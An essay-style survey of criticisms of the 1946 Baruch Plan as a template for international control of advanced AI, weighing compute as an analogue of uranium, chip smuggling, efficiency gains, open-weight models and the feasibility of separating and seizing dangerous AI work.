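# Criticisms of the Baruch Plan as a model for international control of AI

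## The 1946 plan and the case for repeating it with AI

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to place atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented it on 14 June 1946 at the first meeting of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. Under the plan, it would eventually have given them up, and an international body with powers over states would have owned or managed the activities that could be used to make more. The Soviet Union refused the terms, no treaty followed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949. Some campaigners and researchers now want a similar arrangement for advanced artificial intelligence. Critics respond that AI is too different from uranium for the plan to be a useful model, or that it is strange to copy a plan that failed.

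Most of the Baruch Plan's design came from a State Department document three months older, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), dated 16 March. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who led the committee's board of consultants. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading technical expert. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the main historical study of the episode written with AI in mind, treats the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan as separate plans. The distinction is useful because at least one of the modern proposals borrows from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and not from the Baruch Plan.

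### How the Authority was meant to work

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1946 every known way to produce nuclear fuel began with uranium or thorium ore, and making fuel for a power station took the same ore and most of the same steps. If every country kept its own mines and plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to watch lawful factories all over the world and guess which owners meant harm. The consultants judged that inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed taking the dangerous activities out of national hands, so that a uranium mine under a government's control would be a violation in itself, whatever the government said the ore was for.

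An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run all mining, refining and production of fissile material, and would take over existing plants, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would have its own reactors and large laboratories, which would study weapons as well as peaceful uses. The consultants wanted this because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Countries could still build power stations and do peaceful research. The Authority would license and inspect them, and would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb.

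The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. Each government could then seize whatever was on its soil, so they wanted the plants spread among countries in a strategic balance that would leave no power ahead of the others. The United States would hand over its bombs, material and plants in phases, and would continue its atomic work until the Authority existed.

### What Baruch changed, and what the delegates voted on

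Baruch kept the Authority but made the terms harsher. He wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto in atomic matters, so that a violator could not block its own punishment. That punishment was to be "immediate, swift, and sure", and could include atomic attack. He also asked for a survey of Soviet resources as an opening step. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn a lot and give up little in the early stages, and could then walk away.

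The other change, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, was that Baruch moved mining and refining to private industry. The Authority would own or manage only activities "potentially dangerous to world security", and would license or inspect the rest. Summerscales describes international ownership of uranium ore as part of Baruch's plan too, so the sources do not quite agree on how far he went. The role of private business matters more for AI than it did for atomic energy, since private companies own most of the AI industry. A scheme like Baruch's could leave much of the industry in private hands, unlike one based on Acheson and Lilienthal's proposal.

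Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order by putting disarmament before control. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each country's own law would set the penalties for violations. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have had to destroy them before a system of control was in place.

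According to UN records, the final vote of 1946 took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, not in the Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe and others place it. The delegates were voting on the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), which the Commission then sent to the Council. The Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home on 30 December that the Commission had approved the report that day by 10 votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, gave the same count in the New York Herald Tribune. (A history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, gives 31 December, which is the date on the report.) The twelve votes and abstentions also match the membership of the Commission, which consisted of the Council's eleven members plus Canada. The record of the UN Security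 Council's *Hundred and twelfth meeting* (1947) shows that the Council was still debating the report on 25 February.

The Commission did not vote the plan down. It decided by majority, so the Soviet Union had no veto there, although it could have used one later in the Council. The ten members who voted in favour adopted an interim report on principles, not a finished treaty. The report drew heavily on proposals Baruch had submitted on 5 December, and it left for later the Authority's detailed powers, funding and staffing, as well as the transition. Kihss thought the veto over punishment was the only major point still in dispute, while Zaidi and Dafoe believe that both governments were by then negotiating largely for propaganda. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. The Commission fell idle in 1949, and the General Assembly disbanded it in 1952.

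### Who wants something like it for AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Developers make one by processing enormous quantities of data on large numbers of specialised chips, and they call the computing power used "compute". This produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file.

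Campaigner Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which dates from 2024, calls for a treaty that would create a global organisation with authority over the most dangerous AI. By 2025 Guerreschi was working mainly to persuade people around Donald Trump that the United States and China should lead such a treaty together.

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, asked governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for twenty years and to build international institutions in the meantime. One of these would be a joint laboratory for advanced AI, the part of ControlAI's plan that most resembles the Authority's laboratories and reactors. The group has since mainly lobbied legislators, and by December 2025 more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most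 powerful systems, a much more modest demand than international ownership of AI.

Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues made the academic case in 2024, when they revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that they acknowledge this would reduce national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may need solutions on that scale. They also propose a milder option, "NPT+", named after the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. A limited number of states would have advanced AI, under norms for its use and with some sharing of the benefits. They discuss the risk that this would deepen the divide between states with the technology and states without it, which is a longstanding criticism of the nuclear treaty.

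All three proposals come from outside government. The Baruch Plan was the official policy of the United States, then the only state with the bomb, which was offering, at least on paper, to give up its monopoly.

### What the comparison needs to be true

Repeating the plan requires a scarce input that somebody can control. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's scientists gave uranium and thorium "a unique role" because they knew of no other raw material for nuclear fuel. Planners at the time also thought, wrongly, that good ore was rare. Advocates of controlling AI put compute in uranium's place. Advanced chips are a chokepoint because AI cannot do without them and they are physical objects that few companies can make.

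An authority must also be able to separate the dangerous work from the harmless work, and check it. Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants classed mines, refineries and production plants as dangerous. For AI, the obvious candidate is the training of frontier models, with everything else left to companies and states, under licence where necessary. The Commission's scientists knew that this separation was hard even for atomic energy, because most stages of peaceful production were also stages of weapons production. They still found nothing in the available facts that made effective control technologically unfeasible. The Soviet member voted for this finding with the reservation that the committee had only limited information and that most of its conclusions were hypothetical.

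Rival governments also have to consent. The scientists deliberately left this question aside, writing that they were neither discussing nor implying whether control was politically feasible. But the premises depend on one another. A government will accept outsiders in its laboratories more readily if it trusts the checks on its rivals, and checking is much easier when there is one scarce thing to count.

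### Two criticisms that pull against each other

Critics often conflate two complaints. One is that AI is so unlike nuclear technology that even a good nuclear plan would not transfer. Zaidi and Dafoe, who think the comparison is useful, provide much of the evidence for this complaint. Private firms develop most AI, whereas states controlled and paid for early nuclear work. AI research is more open and international, it costs less to enter, and the technology has already spread through the economy. Expanding a nuclear arsenal adds little strategic value once its owner can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar limit for AI. People in 1946 had also just seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, while the accident risks of AI are harder to picture and more theoretical.

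The other complaint is simply that the plan failed, and failed for the very technology that it was designed for.

The criticism that the Baruch Plan failed is in tension with the criticism that AI differs from nuclear technology. The plan's failure is evidence that international control of AI would fail only if the two cases are alike in whatever caused the failure. Every difference listed above makes that harder to believe, so a critic who says that chips are nothing like uranium has a weaker case for citing the plan's failure.

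The two views are compatible only if AI is harder to control than the atom in every respect, so that failure with the easier technology would be bad news for the harder one. Most of the technical differences Zaidi and Dafoe identify do make AI harder to control, but the political differences are mixed. The great powers of 1946 had just fought a war as allies, which should have helped. But in Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement, their relations were much more zero-sum than those of today's great powers, and they knew less about each other. (That judgement dates from 2021 and may hold less well now.) The talks broke down over politics before anyone had built an Authority whose technical design could fail, so they tested whether states would consent to control. The argument that AI would be even harder to control is weakest on that point.

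Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years amount to a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. A near miss would also have been only one case, so it would give optimists no stronger evidence. They advise against using the outcome as the main evidence, and look instead at how officials took in information, formed beliefs and made strategy. Their warning that a shock could have changed the outcome is slightly at odds with their own conclusion that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Their material is also uneven, since historians have written much more about the American side than the Soviet one. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* partly fill that gap.

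Hatz offers another reply to the objection that AI is unlike nuclear technology. In a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, Hatz finds that the comparison mostly serves purposes that do not require the two technologies to be much alike. Some works borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from bidding for dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Other works draw warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Soviet refusal that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in another country's lead. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson, and it comes from the differences between the technologies. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the 1946 plan in yet another way, as proof that serious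 people once proposed drastic options.

This seems right as a defence of studying the Baruch Plan, but it gives much less support to anyone who wants to carry the plan out. Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly would require close similarity, and an international body that owned or licensed frontier AI, as the Authority was to own uranium, would be about as direct a transfer as possible. The sample is also probably biased towards the comparison. It included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, and someone who thought the whole comparison worthless would have had little reason to write one. Guerreschi and ControlAI are asking for institutions, so they need the premises to hold for AI itself, and the other two premises depend heavily on the one about a scarce input.

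## Whether computing power can play the part of uranium

An authority can ration an input only if nobody can get it elsewhere. Economists call a good "excludable" to the extent that its holder can deny it to others. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence researcher Lauren Kahn base much of their case against nuclear models for AI on excludability, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe nuclear control as an export cartel whose members sell nuclear material to countries that want power stations and refuse countries that want bombs. They argue that enriched uranium and plutonium are excludable enough for this to work, but that nothing in AI is.

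Critics consider computing power the closest equivalent to uranium, but they reject the comparison because chips already get past existing controls, a handful of firms dominate the supply only for now, and developers need fewer chips as methods improve.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued the opposite in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is well suited to regulation because outsiders can detect and count it, suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies make it. Uranium has similar advantages once it reaches an enrichment plant, because the plants are large and hard to build and inspectors can weigh their output. But Sastry and colleagues also conceded that progress in algorithms and hardware weakens control over time, that some dangerous models may need little compute, and that controls push excluded countries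 to build their own supply. Some proposals openly accept the cartel logic. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together restrict the inputs of states that stay out.

### The chip supply and its leaks

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to produce most of the world's advanced chips, including many designed by Nvidia in California. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

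Washington has used this position since October 2022 to keep the best chips from China, with some success. About 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. China does have substitutes, as Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced machines. But Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter a month earlier that research had found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. China had not closed the gap by late 2026, though Horowitz and Kahn may be right that the lead is temporary.

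Smuggling is a bigger problem for the analogy with uranium. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, takes the mismatch as a sign of smuggling on that scale. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, so this is an inference, and it covers only one route. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026, it stopped a shipment of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

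How much a leak matters depends on how much of the input a dangerous project needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a nuclear regime must prevent even very small losses. A regime for chips can tolerate larger ones. As a rough calculation, suppose that a chip with its share of a server costs $40,000 and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what a good training run gets from Nvidia's H100. At that price, the intercepted Malaysian shipment would have held some 300 chips, which would need 26 years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. (California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ as its threshold, and the largest runs now exceed it.) But $3 billion buys 75,000 such chips, and one owner who gathered them in one place could finish the same run in under six weeks.

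The American government has also been an unreliable cartel member. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 on similar terms. Controls tightened elsewhere on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed licensing requirements on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data, also found Chinese companies offering restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in Russia.

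The official title of the November rules refers to "remote access", a problem that uranium never posed. A customer can rent a chip in another country and use it over the internet without importing anything. Enforcement also burdens lawful users. Bankers quoted by Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

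Controls can still restrict access to compute. China would presumably have far more than a tenth of the new supply if it could buy freely. The controls have raised China's costs and delayed its purchases, which is useful to a country trying to stay ahead but much less useful to an authority that has to guarantee nobody is building a forbidden model.

### Better methods shrink the requirement

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations because that is what it takes today to build a model that the parties consider too dangerous. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the same model will need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations after three years, so a developer could build it with an eighth of the permitted compute.

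Doubling is a fair guess, at least for the recent past. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of the publicly known training recipes and best public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a model that now needs the treaty's 10²⁶ would need only 1.5 × 10²⁵ in three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found a faster rate, with the compute requirement halving roughly every eight months since 2012, which would bring it down to 4.4 × 10²⁴ over the same three years.

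Patel and Han's runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the treaty limit in the example. Their figure is probably too low for the frontier, because many innovations help little in small runs but a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

The newest evidence, from the frontier developer OpenAI, is more dramatic but harder to use. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) gives OpenAI's losses since 2022, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about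 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Seven can't go directly into the formula above, because loss falls when a company uses more chips as well as when it improves its methods. Under the usual scaling law, loss equals a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of effective compute, which is operations multiplied by efficiency. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore requires the *logarithm* of effective compute to grow at least seven times faster. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now be growing by a factor of 2⁷, or 128, each year. If better methods accounted for all of that growth, the treaty's 10²⁶ would drop below 10²⁴ within a year. This is not a forecast, because some of the growth must have come from larger runs, and separating the two effects would require figures for the compute used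 for each model.

The jump may also have a more mundane explanation. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If the jump reflects delayed gains arriving together, the curve should flatten. This fits reasonably well with the figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. A doubling or tripling every year still looks like the sensible planning assumption, though several years' worth of gains can arrive in a few months.

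A limit on pretraining would also miss gains made later in training. OpenAI's models improved enormously during those same three flat years, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect across open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With loss held constant, their capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall. A treaty would therefore have to count the compute used in every stage of training.

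Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss, which would at least capture gains in pretraining efficiency that a limit on compute misses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but warned of drawbacks. According to Lorica's summary, one drawback is that companies waiting under the cap could spend the time finding better ways to train, which is also a weakness of a limit on compute. Loss is also a property of a model rather than something customs officers can stop, so replacing limits on compute with limits on loss would give up most of what made compute look like uranium.

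### Finished models copy

Unlike a country that gives away plutonium, a company that gives away its model weights still has them, and so does everyone who downloads them, permanently. Controls on chips restrict who can train a model, but they don't stop people from copying a finished one, which takes far less hardware to run than it took to train. Running a model also gets cheaper quickly. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

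Weights can leave a company through theft, but many companies publish them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best open-weight models and found when a publicly available closed model first reached them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag is probably somewhat longer, since companies often have stronger unreleased models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months using a different measure.

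The lag looks slightly longer for dangerous abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. An authority that discovered this ability after the release could not have recalled the model.

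Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it requires neither stolen nor published weights. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets some of the benefit of the other company's compute through an ordinary customer account. It is hard to say how much this has helped Chinese developers, because smuggled chips, rented chips and good engineering could also have narrowed the gap.

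If distillation explains most of the catching up, followers depend on having a leader to copy, and an international halt at the frontier would slow them too, because they would have no stronger model to learn from. The three-month lag measures how quickly companies follow a moving frontier and is weak evidence of how quickly they would advance alone. Horowitz and Kahn's argument about fast followers is therefore much stronger against export controls, which leave the leader free to continue, than against a Baruch-style plan that also binds the leader.

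### Controlling only the largest clusters

Advocates of a compute regime can also reply that it does not need to control every chip. If the danger comes from the largest training runs, the authority can ignore laptops, phones and small data centres, and concentrate on clusters with tens of thousands of advanced chips. Whoever builds such a cluster has to buy the chips, house them and supply them with as much electricity as a town uses. Smuggling a few hundred chips at a time would matter only once one buyer had collected a great many.

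This is a good reply, but the regime works only until efficiency gains allow the forbidden model to be trained on a cluster small enough to hide. Under the earlier assumptions, performing 10²⁵ operations in three months takes about 3,200 chips, and 10²⁴ takes about 320, roughly the number in the Malaysian shipment. The table shows how long it would be before a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations could be trained on a hidden cluster of either size.

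| Yearly gain in efficiency | Hidden cluster of 3,200 chips | Hidden cluster of 320 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

The first two rows use the measured rates above, and the third is a guess at what a sustained acceleration might look like. All three are a little generous, because they assume that the hidden chips never get any faster. The authority could lower its limit each year to keep up, but it would then have to watch more and more data centres doing ordinary work. A treaty that also restricted research into better training methods might slow this progress, since developers find many improvements by running large experiments.

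So a regime of this kind would provide roughly two to seven years before small clusters became a serious problem. That time may well be worth having, but Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants were designing a permanent institution.

### How scarce uranium really was

Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with a technology that depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". American officials saw uranium in much the same way in 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought high-grade uranium ore was rare enough for two governments to corner the supply. Roosevelt and Churchill had created the Combined Development Trust for this purpose in June 1944, with Groves as its chairman. The Trust bought up the output of the Belgian Congo, which had the richest ore then known, and contracted for more than 1,500 tonnes in 1944 alone. It pursued thorium in Brazil and the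 Dutch East Indies. It asked Sweden for an option on its low-grade deposits, but Sweden refused.

In December 1945 Groves reported that the Trust's partners controlled about 97% of the uranium from countries then producing it. He guessed that the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) reports that Soviet search teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany in 1945, which by one participant's account saved the Soviet project about a year. After that the Soviet Union mined uranium in Czechoslovakia, Saxony, Poland, Bulgaria and its own Central Asian republics. Much of the ore was poor by Congolese standards, but the Soviet government mined it regardless of expense. Groves's 97% figure reflected what countries had been mining before uranium had much military value, so it was a bad guide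 to what they could mine afterwards. Within about a decade the United States had found plenty of uranium on its own territory.

Ore was therefore a much weaker chokepoint than the planners of 1946 assumed, and later nuclear controls concentrated instead on the difficult industrial steps of enriching uranium and separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Horowitz and Kahn call plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals", but these excludable inputs are manufactured in reactors and enrichment plants, much as advanced chips are manufactured with ASML's machines. This removes much of the contrast Horowitz and Kahn draw, but differences in quantity and copying remain. Bomb designers learned to use less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum, whereas no minimum has been found for training compute. A trained model can also be copied and downloaded, unlike a bomb.

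The history of uranium weakens the case for relying on the chip monopoly. Groves knew that the Soviet Union had low-grade ore but underestimated how much a determined government would pay to use it. China is in a similar position with Huawei's chips. They are worse than Nvidia's and harder to make in quantity, but a determined government can use more of them and pay for the extra electricity.

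## Whether dangerous AI work can be separated, taken over and checked

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the Atomic Development Authority run only dangerous atomic activities and leave the rest to nations and companies. Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants thought a total monopoly would be hard to live under and might turn countries against the scheme. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of a bomb-maker's three problems: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality and quantity, and making a weapon from it. By this test, the Authority would run even research on explosives, while nations and companies could keep radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and, under light supervision, power stations.

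The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because fuel for the power stations had to come from the Authority's plants, which would generate electricity as a by-product. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about another kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the Authority would have run roughly half of any large atomic power industry. AI has a similar dependence, since hospitals and software companies use models from frontier training runs. But the consultants believed the Authority could make its fuel useless for bombs before leasing it out, and AI developers have no reliable way to make a model useless for harm before releasing it.

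### One model for medicine, coding and attack

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) object that no "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI in this way. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this. But an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Coding is perhaps the clearest case, because a model does much the same work to find flaws in software whether the programmer wants to fix them or break in.

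Horowitz and Kahn make the economic version of this objection in their AI Frontiers essay. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every sector, so a badly drawn line between permitted and forbidden work would do far more economic damage. They also argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even one old bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. If so, no natural point separates permitted models from forbidden ones. They allow that superintelligence might create such a point, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

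The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line either. Governments negotiated the thresholds, and most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. Iran's 2015 agreement with the great powers, for example, capped enrichment at 3.67%, while bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Nothing physical changes at 3.67%, and a country that reaches it has already done most of the work of getting to 90%. The consultants of 1946 warned that their own line "will not stay fixed".

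Röhrlich is right that critics make the line between safe and dangerous nuclear work look clearer than it is. But the negotiators with Iran argued over a quantity that inspectors can measure and that has a known relation to bombs. A compute limit such as 10²⁶ operations is just as arbitrary and roughly as measurable, but it indicates danger much less reliably, and better methods keep changing what a developer can do with that much compute.

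In a related complaint, an essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI. According to the essay, the real competition is over inputs: compute, chip factories, talent and energy. But inspectors can count chips and factories, so this is a better argument against counting models than against counting inputs.

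The generality objection is strongest against a plan that would put all capable AI under an international body. It is weaker against ControlAI's proposal to prohibit only superintelligence, which would leave today's medical and coding models in use. Even that ban would stop training runs that might have produced better medicine.

### Denatured fuel and filtered training data

The consultants planned to keep reactor fuel in the safe category by "denaturing" it. They would mix uranium-235 or plutonium with a chemically identical isotope of the same element, making it unsuitable for a bomb but still usable in a reactor. A bomb-maker would then have to separate the isotopes again in a large plant or invent a much more ingenious weapon. The consultants estimated that someone who diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Time called their statement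 on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

On 9 April, twelve days after the report's publication, the Department of State (1946) released a statement by twelve of the bomb project's own experts, including Oppenheimer. They warned that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that it would be unwise to count on it for even a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that no separation plants existed.

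Denaturing works for uranium, since nobody can make a bomb from sufficiently diluted uranium without enriching it again, but the consultants were wrong to think it would work for plutonium. They expected the isotopes plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which build up in power reactors, to make the material useless for weapons. Their scientific advisers already knew of bomb designs that might overcome the problem, and tests in the late 1940s proved those designs, according to the lecture notes in Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021). In 1962 the United States exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium, with a yield below 20 kilotons, and kept the fact secret until 1977, as the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor Grade Plutonium* records. If the Authority had leased denatured plutonium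 to power stations around the world, it would have been distributing bomb material.

AI developers have a rough equivalent of denaturing, although the critics above do not draw the comparison. They can remove hazardous material from the training data and hope the resulting model is useful but harmless. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot did this with cyberattack material before publishing the model's weights. The filtered model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered version and 33% for its predecessor. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

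This is probably because hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering seems to work better on specialised knowledge. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with about seven billion weights. The models did not readily relearn the material during 10,000 steps of further training on it, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could bypass the filter.

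Filtering is also easier to undo than isotope mixing, at least for skills. The twelve experts of 1946 thought that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. Someone who downloads a model's weights can train it on hacking material with a modest number of chips. An authority would therefore do better to copy the 1946 scheme's leasing arrangement, under which the Authority would permanently own the fuel and visit the reactors that used it. An AI authority could keep the most capable models on its own servers and sell answers from them, which would let it refuse some requests and withdraw a model later.

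### Taking over private companies

The US government owned the country's atomic plants in 1946, even though companies such as DuPont operated them, so a single owner could have handed them over. AI has many private owners. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built only two.

Far more money is involved now than in 1946. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or a little under $40 billion in today's money. An authority that took over Anthropic would have to pay the shareholders and either honour those commitments or negotiate its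 way out of them. The 1946 consultants listed compensation for uranium deposits among their "extremely difficult policy questions" and left it for later.

Private leadership of AI development also means that company heads decide which models to release. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with these executives' power to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model is less direct, since it comes from what other people later do with it. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

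This seems right. The nearest precedent is perhaps the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project that the US government published in August 1945. Soviet scientists studied it closely, but they still had to build reactors and factories before they could apply what it described, whereas people can use a released model the same day. On the other hand, the concentration of power that worries Gibbons would make an authority's work easier in one respect, because the authority could control most frontier releases by binding only a few companies.

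States can command those companies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the models became unavailable worldwide. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis described the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the president's executive order on pre-release access had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations, but in June an existing law was enough for the government to act.

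The June order is good evidence that private ownership alone would not stop a determined government, but it is weaker evidence that international control would work. The US government was ordering an American company whose models ran on servers the company could switch off. The same order would not have worked on a model whose weights had been published, and withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from training the next one. An international authority would have to act through national governments or have powers over companies that no international body now has.

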